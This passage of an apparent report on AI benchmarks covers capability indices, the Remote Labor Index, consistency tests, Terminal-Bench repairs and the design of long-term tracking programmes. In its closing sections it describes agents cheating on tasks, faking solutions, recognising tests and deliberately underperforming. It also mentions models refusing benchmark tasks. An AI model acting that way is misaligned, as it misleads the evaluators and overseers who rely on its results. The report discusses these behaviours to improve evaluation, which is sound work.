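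Comparing models with professionals stops being informative once the models nearly always win. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* instead rates models against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1,866, and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out later and costs more, has 1,830. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance. The ratings don't measure how often a model would beat a person.

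GDPval's occupations include social workers, concierges and recreation workers, who spend much of their time with other people. Because GDPval tests finished documents, it can cover only their paperwork. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context about the task, so users who explain less than the experts did will probably get worse results.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. According to The Decoder, it includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total (an average of $600 each). Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

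| Best result | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the latest figure, about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise took only 13 months and is among the clearest signs that recent progress extends well beyond programming. The models don't account for all of it, though, because the mid-2026 results used stronger harnesses than the earlier ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

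In autumn 2025, the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent did so on one in forty freelance projects. Both tests use paid work and human judges. The results most likely differ because a freelance client needs a complete product, often several files that have to fit together, and one serious fault is enough to make the agent's version worse than the professional's. A suite can therefore represent an occupation but leave out most of its difficulty if the tasks are smaller than the real jobs.

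Freelance projects are still limited to work that someone can do from instructions and deliver as a product. They leave out most of what an employee does between projects, and they provide little evidence about the advice and information that make up half of ChatGPT's messages.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a wider range of work, with 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%. With only about two tasks per branch, the benchmark can't show whether a model is good at the work in any one branch. It also includes only work whose outcome can be verified.

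### Consistency on easy questions

All these tests measure how much difficult work a model can do, but much everyday use consists of easy requests, where people expect the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google team started with examples of embarrassing AI mistakes on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Then they wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but not the skill required. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team dropped any question that fewer than three of them got right. After a further check for ambiguity, 136 families of four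 similar questions remained.

Each model answers every question six times. For a question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, which is the chance that all 16 answers are right. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. Its ordinary accuracy is 96%, but the question with the mistake scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores a third.

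| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks 12th of the 18 models here, although it leads the GDPval ratings. It ranks this low partly because it refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points.

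Visual errors, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, account for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning hardly helps with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle after the researchers had changed its key condition.

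The results don't show how often models fail at ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models get wrong, and 58% of those questions involve an image. On the text-only questions, the nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97%. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, slightly below Opus 5.5's accuracy over the whole set. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right, and whose mistakes were independent, would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time. The researchers didn't give people the variants or ask them to answer the same question again, so the study can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

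Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when all 16 answers must be right. The larger gap may matter more to a business that automates thousands of simple requests.

### What is still hard to test

Long conversations are difficult to turn into a benchmark because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Anthropic found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds. A fixed script of 13 messages would stop making sense as soon as the model gave an answer the scriptwriter hadn't expected. A second model can play the user, but its messages may be clearer and more patient than a person's. Paying people to hold the conversations is more realistic but expensive to repeat for every new model version.

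Work that depends on private context is also hard to test. When Anthropic asked people which of their tasks AI would never do, they most often answered that it lacks the judgement and awareness of context their work requires. Companies can't publish the emails, customer histories and half-documented systems that supply this context. Simulated workplaces such as TheAgentCompany can substitute only for context that somebody can write down. A company could build a useful private test from its own records, but anyone else would find the results hard to compare.

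Survey respondents with at least 15 years' experience were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. A benchmark can check whether a model writes a tactful message to an angry colleague, but whether the colleague calms down depends on the two people's history and what happens next.

Some results also take months to appear. A business plan, a training programme or advice about changing careers may look excellent at first and turn out badly. Judges who grade the text immediately are grading how convincing it is. Grading the outcome instead requires a comparison group, since plans also fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and a newer version of the model may be out before the results are known. Simulations such as Vending-Bench and replayed news such as FutureSim shorten the wait, but only when a computer can work out a decision's consequences or a newspaper has already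 reported them. Neither is true for most practical guidance, the largest single use of ChatGPT.

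## Can scores from many tests be combined into one measure that holds over years?

Even a good benchmark rarely stays useful for long, because it can't distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right. For example, o1 and o3 would both do so on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 60 benchmarks that found nearly half of them saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Developers then move to newer tests, which can be too hard to distinguish between older models. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. As a result, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common.

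In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical way around this. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

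expected score = s(a(C − D)), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. The function s turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose a = 1 for two tests and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the old test. Since s(1) is 73%, its ability is 1. It scores 27% on the new test, and s(−1) is 27%, so the new test's difficulty is 2. Model B takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 2. We can now compare B with every model that took the old test, and the formula predicts that B would score 88% on it.

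The comparison is only as reliable as the scores that link the two tests. If Model A had scored 35% on the new test, through luck or because its developer had trained it on similar tasks, the new test's difficulty and B's ability would both come out at about 1.6. B's lead over A would shrink by more than a third, even though B's own result was the same. Using many models that took both tests reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if most of them were trained on tasks similar to those in the new test.

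A test's steepness, a, describes how quickly scores rise with ability. When a = 2, scores go from 27% to 73% over one unit of ability, instead of the two units it takes when a = 1. A steeper test distinguishes similar models well but, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, it saturates quickly.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They included only models with at least four scores, and fitted the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced all the scores together. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points.

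Epoch AI also corrects for guessing and for known errors in the tests. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version, so it treats 57% as the highest possible score. A raw score of 40% therefore becomes 70%. If a model has results at several effort settings, Epoch AI uses the best one. It refits everything whenever it adds a model or benchmark, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

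Ho and colleagues checked the index against an outside measure, METR's time horizons, which use the scale in human hours described earlier. They used about 60% of the models METR had tested to relate the index to the horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests software work, as METR does. METR's horizons have since become one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so later agreement between the two is partly due to that overlap.

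Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year equals one doubling about every 4.3 months.

### How much does one number capture?

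A single score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they do. Epoch AI compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single score would miss. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum captures about half the variation. Its largest weights are all positive and similar in size across science, coding and maths benchmarks, so it seems to reflect general ability.

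The second sum gives positive weights to agent tasks such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The sum is only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

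Zhu used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The first component captures 79% of the variation in these scores. Cleaner data may explain part of the difference from Epoch's figure, since Epoch combined results from several testers and had to estimate missing scores. The two analyses also used different models and benchmarks.

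Much of this common factor is progress over time, as release date explains about half the variation in it. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is so large that there may have been no real fall. Epoch AI likewise warns about its correlations that a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on nearly any test, so benchmarks that span many years correlate more easily.

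Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on four benchmarks of professional or agent work, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, from their scores on the other tests. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The three factors did better with the most accurate prediction methods, but the average did better with a different family of methods. A single number can therefore predict most of the variation on these benchmarks, but it is much less clear how many further abilities there are. Earlier studies cited by Zhu found three factors or eight, depending partly on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

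### Why models improve at everything together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

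Transfer between skills and separate work on each skill can produce the same benchmark scores. If a company has one team working on coding and another on writing, and each adds one unit of ability per release without helping the other, coding and writing scores will be perfectly correlated. They would also be correlated this way if practice at code made models better writers. The common factor is therefore good evidence that released models improve in many domains together, but not that transfer is the cause. Removing the effect of release date doesn't solve the problem, because a company with more money can spend more on both teams.

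Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic made its models excellent at agentic coding, but they did not become exceptional at advanced maths without further work. Developers' heavy spending on training data for individual industries is stronger evidence, though they might do this even if skills transferred well between tasks. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the common factor, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

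If the contingent explanation is right, the index can keep rising only while developers can afford to pay for each improvement separately.

### What the choice of tests does to the index

The ECI now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Going by their subjects, at least eight of the benchmarks are mainly about programming and another eight about maths, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. Only one, Lech Mazur Writing, mainly tests writing.

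Suppose, with invented figures, that models gain 10 points a year in coding and 4 in writing. An index that weights the two skills equally rises 7 points a year, while one that weights every test equally and has eight coding tests for each writing test rises 9.3. The real calculation is more complicated than an average, but the number of tests still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

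A 10-point gain near the top of the scale also reflects a different mix of skills from a 10-point gain near the bottom. Fourteen of the benchmarks are mostly older tests with developer-reported scores, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, and many of them cover language, common sense or facts. They help separate weak models but can no longer separate the best ones. At the top, a model's position depends on tests that leading models still fail, including DeepSWE, FrontierCode and FrontierMath, along with broader ones such as the Remote Labor Index.

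A drop in writing quality like the one in GPT-5.2 would hardly affect the index. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

### The indices of late 2026

AI companies and evaluators have built their own versions of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview introduced the company's version, the AECI, which combines internal and public benchmarks. The two indexes agree closely on some older models. On the AECI, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, compared with 142.7 and 147.1 on Epoch's index.

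METR estimates that AECI scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably drove much of the gain but found no decisive evidence for this. In the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions.

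Apparent accelerations are easy to find by chance. When Ho and colleagues simulated model releases, their procedure usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. METR's estimate comes from its own analysis, so that error rate doesn't apply directly, but a 1.9-fold change in one company's index still needs support from other evidence.

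OpenAI's November report on research acceleration includes the company's own version, "OpenAI ECI", as a measure of research output, next to lines of code changed and the number of experiments. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe another index, MCI, which uses a separate statistical model, alongside their time horizons. Scores on these indices can't be compared directly with Epoch's unless someone has put them on a common scale.

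Pretraining loss could serve as a measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, and explained why loss is not enough.

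The main problem is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss, yet it is 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

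Kaplan also objects that companies could change their measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test, and that a limit based on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He wants companies to track several things instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Losses also can't be compared directly between companies, since each company measures loss on its own code.

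### Are the units the same size?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's graph whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, made a more basic objection in August 2026. To say that progress has sped up, we need a scale whose units all represent the same amount of ability, just as one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature at 10 degrees and at 80. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such units.

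The size of one unit of ability in the ECI depends on the choice of s, and other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well. With a = 1, going from 50% to 73% on a test counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The formula assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness.

The choice of scale can decide whether progress looks steady. Here are four invented models, released a year apart, with the same abilities expressed in three ways:

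| Model | C | e^C | ln C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| Third | 3 | 20.1 | 1.10 |
| Fourth | 4 | 54.6 | 1.39 |

Progress is steady in the first column of figures, accelerates in the second and slows in the third. The order of the models never changes, and each column contains the same information.

The ECI and METR's time horizon differ in much this way, since the horizon grows roughly exponentially as the ECI rises linearly. Lewis uses horizons of 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If every hour of horizon represented the same amount of ability, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But the horizon doubled a little over once in that upgrade, compared with about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

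Lewis also doubts the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in coding, maths and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They are also, on average, about one and a half times as steep as the older ones. The apparent speed-up could therefore come partly from joining old and new tests. METR's original suite similarly joined tasks that take seconds with much longer ones, so the two measures may share a distortion rather than confirm each other.

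### The case for an acceleration

Epoch AI says its scale is linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The benchmark scores can't establish this. A better defence is to accept that the units may be unequal and ask how that could affect the trend. Smoothly stretching a scale turns steady progress into a gradual curve, but it can't produce a sharp bend at one date. A sharp bend therefore means that something changed, either in the models or in the tests.

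Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But some smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't prove that progress sped up suddenly.

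If the bend comes from a join between tests, any model that reaches a certain level of ability should seem to improve faster, whether or not it uses reasoning. The two separate lines count against this, but models with and without reasoning overlap little in ability, which makes it hard to test. In the results of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5, a strong model without reasoning, has an ability of 2.09, slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. WeirdML V2, the one measure without an acceleration, is a single benchmark and so has no such join. That fits Lewis's explanation, although the other explanations above are also possible.

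The size and timing of the change differ between measures. Epoch AI estimates a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI and a 40% one in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. Progress plausibly sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but "almost twice as fast" describes progress on the ECI, not in ability generally.

### What the scales are still good for

Lewis's objection doesn't apply to rankings, because stretching a scale never changes the order of models. But rankings still have margins of error. On the ECI, o3 is clearly above o1, since their 90% intervals don't overlap (145.3 to 148.5 and 140.9 to 143.7). Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, 142.6 to 147.3, overlaps both. When Ho and colleagues published their paper, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another on its scale, or four to five months of progress. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the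 same time, as a customer choosing between them would, because otherwise the ranking mostly reflects their release dates.

A change in trend is also meaningful if the scale stays fixed. An analyst can keep the same tests and fitted difficulties and check whether new models are gaining more points per year than old ones did. The result applies only to that scale and mix of tests, but it is enough to flag a change worth investigating. Delays in calendar time are a safer measure because stretching the scale doesn't change them. If one company's models reach a given score eight months after another's, the delay is still eight months on the stretched scale.

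The most useful way to check whether coding gains carry over is to compare a model's actual score on each test with the score its overall ability predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. If successive models scored further and further above prediction on coding and further below it on writing, their abilities would be growing more uneven, even if the overall index rose in a straight line. Detecting this reliably would require several writing tests, but the ECI has only one.

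## How should multi-step ability be tracked from year to year?

A statistical index can combine tests that were designed separately, but it is limited to the tasks their builders chose. Someone starting a tracking programme today can plan for year-to-year comparisons from the beginning. METR and the Terminal-Bench team have worked out much of what such a programme needs, often because something went wrong in an earlier version.

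### Which tasks to include

A benchmark score estimates how a model would do on a wider population of tasks, so designers should define that population before they collect tasks. One workable definition is computer work that a skilled person could finish in an hour to a week from written instructions. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it had no strict rule for choosing the additions, and its trend shifted slightly. METR concluded that defining the population matters more than it had realized.

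Designers should then divide the population of tasks by domain, by length and by how easy the results are to check. In most existing suites, the long tasks are largely software tasks with automatic tests. If a model does worse on short office tasks than on these, nobody can tell whether the domain or the checking is responsible. A better suite has short and long tasks in every domain, some with automatic checks and some that experts grade. When designers retire a task, they should replace it with one from the same group.

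Dividing the tasks by four domains, three lengths and two kinds of checking makes 24 groups, so even a set of 240 tasks has only ten in each group. Results for a whole domain may be precise enough to use, but results for a single group won't be.

Some of the tasks should be anchor tasks, which stay unchanged from one version of the suite to the next so that scores from different years can be linked. They need to be private, or developers will train on them. Outsiders then can't check them, though an independent auditor could, and the programme can publish a few examples from each group. The anchors also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Comparing anchors with new tasks of the same kind can help detect a leak. If recent models do unusually well on the anchors and older models don't, the anchors have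 probably leaked.

Anchor tasks eventually become too easy, so the programme has to add longer tasks before that happens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On the harder version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench, the same two models scored 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points.

METR ran short of hard tasks in 2026. METR's Joel Becker says in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could have moved its estimate at the time for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability.

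At METR's November growth rate of about tenfold a year, a test suite meant to last a year needs tasks about ten times as long as those today's best models finish half the time. If those tasks now take a person a 40-hour working week, next year's hardest tasks would have to take about 400 hours.

### Terminal-Bench and the cost of repairs

Tasks also break. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks had gone through human review, AI review and attempts to cheat before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. The audit found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks:

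- In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task asked for a faster database query, and the tests also required every byte of the database file to stay the same, which the instructions never mentioned.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 29%, the time, memory or disk space was too small for a correct solution to run reliably.

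Some tasks had more than one problem. The repaired version, 2.1, came out in May 2026.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but some scores changed a lot. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, while the two weakest combinations scored lower than before. A line fitted to all 19 would convert an old score of 60% into about 64.5%, but Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above that line. A programme that used the line to update old scores could therefore be badly wrong about a particular model.

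Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and fixed 19. The team removed two tasks because they were saturated, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it five times out of five. The other 47 tasks kept their content, but their time limits may have changed because version 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task.

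Removing easy tasks from a benchmark lowers scores even if the models stay the same. Fable 5's score of 33.8% on version 3.0 is equivalent to solving 25 of 74 tasks. Without two tasks that every model solves, its score would fall to 23 of 72, or 31.9%. Year-to-year comparisons should therefore use only the tasks that both versions share.

The Terminal-Bench team now numbers its versions so that users can tell how much work an update requires:

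| Number that changes | What the team changed | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (3.0.0 to 4.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Run the models again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grading | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation or other details that don't affect scores | Keep the results |

Since version 3.0, the agent has worked in one isolated environment and the grading software has run in another. The team keeps copies of the agent's files that pass between them, so if someone later finds an unfair test, the team can regrade those files without paying for new runs, even after a developer has withdrawn the model.

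Unless versions are clearly labeled, one benchmark name can refer to several tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's own repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, including fixes to nine tasks whose outside software had changed. Z.ai published another repaired version. Scores from all three versions are labeled Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the tasks differ.

A tracking programme can find many faults with little effort by running each task's reference solution before every round of testing. If a correct solution starts failing, something in the test has changed. AI auditors also help, but people have to make the final decision on whether a flagged task is faulty. On 34 tasks from another collection, Buchanan and colleagues' auditors flagged 14, and reviewers confirmed 12. The auditors also missed several faults, including a wrong reference answer.

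### Running old and new models together

Evaluators should rerun some older models on each new version of the suite. If last year's best model scored 50% on the old tasks and scores 58% on the revised ones, a new model's 60% is a gain of 2 percentage points, not 10. Published scores are a poor substitute for these reruns. When Mehta and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7 Code themselves, it scored lower than it had on the leaderboard.

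Rerunning older models costs money and may become impossible. METR left out 19 earlier models when it updated its time horizons. Some were no longer publicly available, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR used its old software to test two models on the new tasks before their developers withdrew them. A programme should likewise run its new tasks on any model due to be withdrawn, and include at least one open-weight model, because anyone can keep a copy indefinitely.

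Each new model should be tested with two harnesses. A fixed harness, the same for every model and year, shows how much of the improvement is due to the model. The best harness available at the time shows what users can get. Running both doubles the computing bill, and someone has to find the best harness. METR searches for it on separate tasks to avoid tuning it to the tasks it scores.

The time limit can affect scores as much as the harness does. At Terminal-Bench's normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, because Terminus-2 had mainly made the model slower. Overall, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time.

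No single kind of budget is fair to every model:

- A time limit penalises models on slow servers.
- A token limit favours models that write little. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.
- A limit in dollars reflects what customers care about, but prices change, so the same $10 buys more work next year.

The programme should record all three and report scores at a few spending levels, such as $5, $25 and $100 a task. Readers can then see whether a new model scores better at the same cost or only because more was spent on each task.

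### Timing people

Measuring how long people take to complete a task becomes very expensive when the task is long. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. At the same rate, one attempt at a 400-hour task would cost $20,000.

A reasonable compromise is to have several people do each task that takes up to a day, time people on a few of the week-long tasks, and have experts estimate how long the rest would take. The experts shouldn't know how models did on the tasks, and they should first estimate times for some tasks with known times to show how accurate they are. The programme should mark which times are estimates.

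Errors in human completion times don't average out. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could range from zero to 60%.

The rules for the people being timed also have to stay the same. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model to estimate how long tasks would take a typical AI researcher without AI help, whereas METR allowed some participants to use language models. If people may use the latest AI, they will get faster every year. A task that took eight hours might then take four, and the same model's measured horizon would halve.

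### Grading work that no program can check

Automatic checks are cheap and consistent, but they pass many software changes that maintainers would reject. Experts can judge whether work is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

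The programme can check whether the experts' standards have drifted by mixing old answers, unlabelled, with the new ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that graders accepted 24 of 60 answers from an old model in 2026 (40%). In 2027, they accept 19 of the same 60 (32%) and 30 of 60 from a new model (50%). The new model's gain is 10 points when compared with the old model's 2026 score, but 18 points when both are graded by the 2027 standard.

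Sixty answers measure the change in standards only roughly. If 8 of them went from accepted to rejected and 3 went the other way, the acceptance rate would fall by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of more than 5. A more precise method is to have the same experts grade old and new work in the same session, as in the blind comparisons described earlier. This adds a cost every year, because the old work has to be graded again.

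### Cheating and recognising the test

Before accepting a task, the Terminal-Bench team runs an agent that tries to pass without doing the work. If the agent succeeds, the task needs repair. The Laguna developers deleted later versions of the code from their software tasks, because an agent could have looked up the original fix. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 team lets agents use the internet but instructs them not to look for solutions to the particular task, and found this instruction "surprisingly effective".

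Agents will still find new ways to cheat, so people have to read suspicious runs, as METR's reviewers do. The programme should apply the same review to old and new models. Otherwise, a newer model could appear worse only because reviewers had become better at catching cheating. The programme should also report the share of runs with cheating separately, since a model that solves 60% of tasks honestly is more useful than one that solves the same 60% and fakes another 20%.

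A model may also detect that it is being tested and work more carefully than it would for a customer, or deliberately perform badly. Reviewers can search its reasoning for remarks about a test, but it may detect a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to compare success rates on two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test, such as artificial file names, and one that looks like ordinary work. If the rates differ, the test score is a poor guide to normal use. Preparing and reviewing the pairs takes time, so a programme could do this for perhaps one task in ten.

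### Publishing results and measuring small gains

The programme should report results by domain before any total, because a total depends on how much weight each domain gets. Each result needs an uncertainty interval, and the programme should choose its main comparisons before it sees the scores. Three new models and four domains make twelve comparisons. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level.

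The arithmetic for a single comparison is simple. Suppose an old and a new model each try the same 200 tasks once:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 90 |
| Only the new model succeeds | 25 |
| Only the old model succeeds | 15 |
| Both models fail | 70 |

The new model scores 57.5% and the old one 52.5%, a gain of 5 points. If b is the number of tasks that only the new model solves, c the number that only the old one solves, and n the total, then:

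standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In this example, the standard error is √(40 − 0.5) / 200, or about 3.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, so the gain could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 tasks that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would happen about 15% of the time.

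If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the standard error would be about 5.0 points, because one model might get an easier sample. With shared tasks, the difficulty is the same for both models, and the 160 tasks on which they got the same result add nothing to the difference between their scores. Separate samples would need 500 tasks per model to match the precision of 200 shared ones.

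Detecting small gains takes many tasks, even when the models attempt the same ones. If the models still disagree on a fifth of the tasks, detecting a true 5-point gain four times out of five takes about 620 tasks, and detecting a 10-point gain takes about 150.

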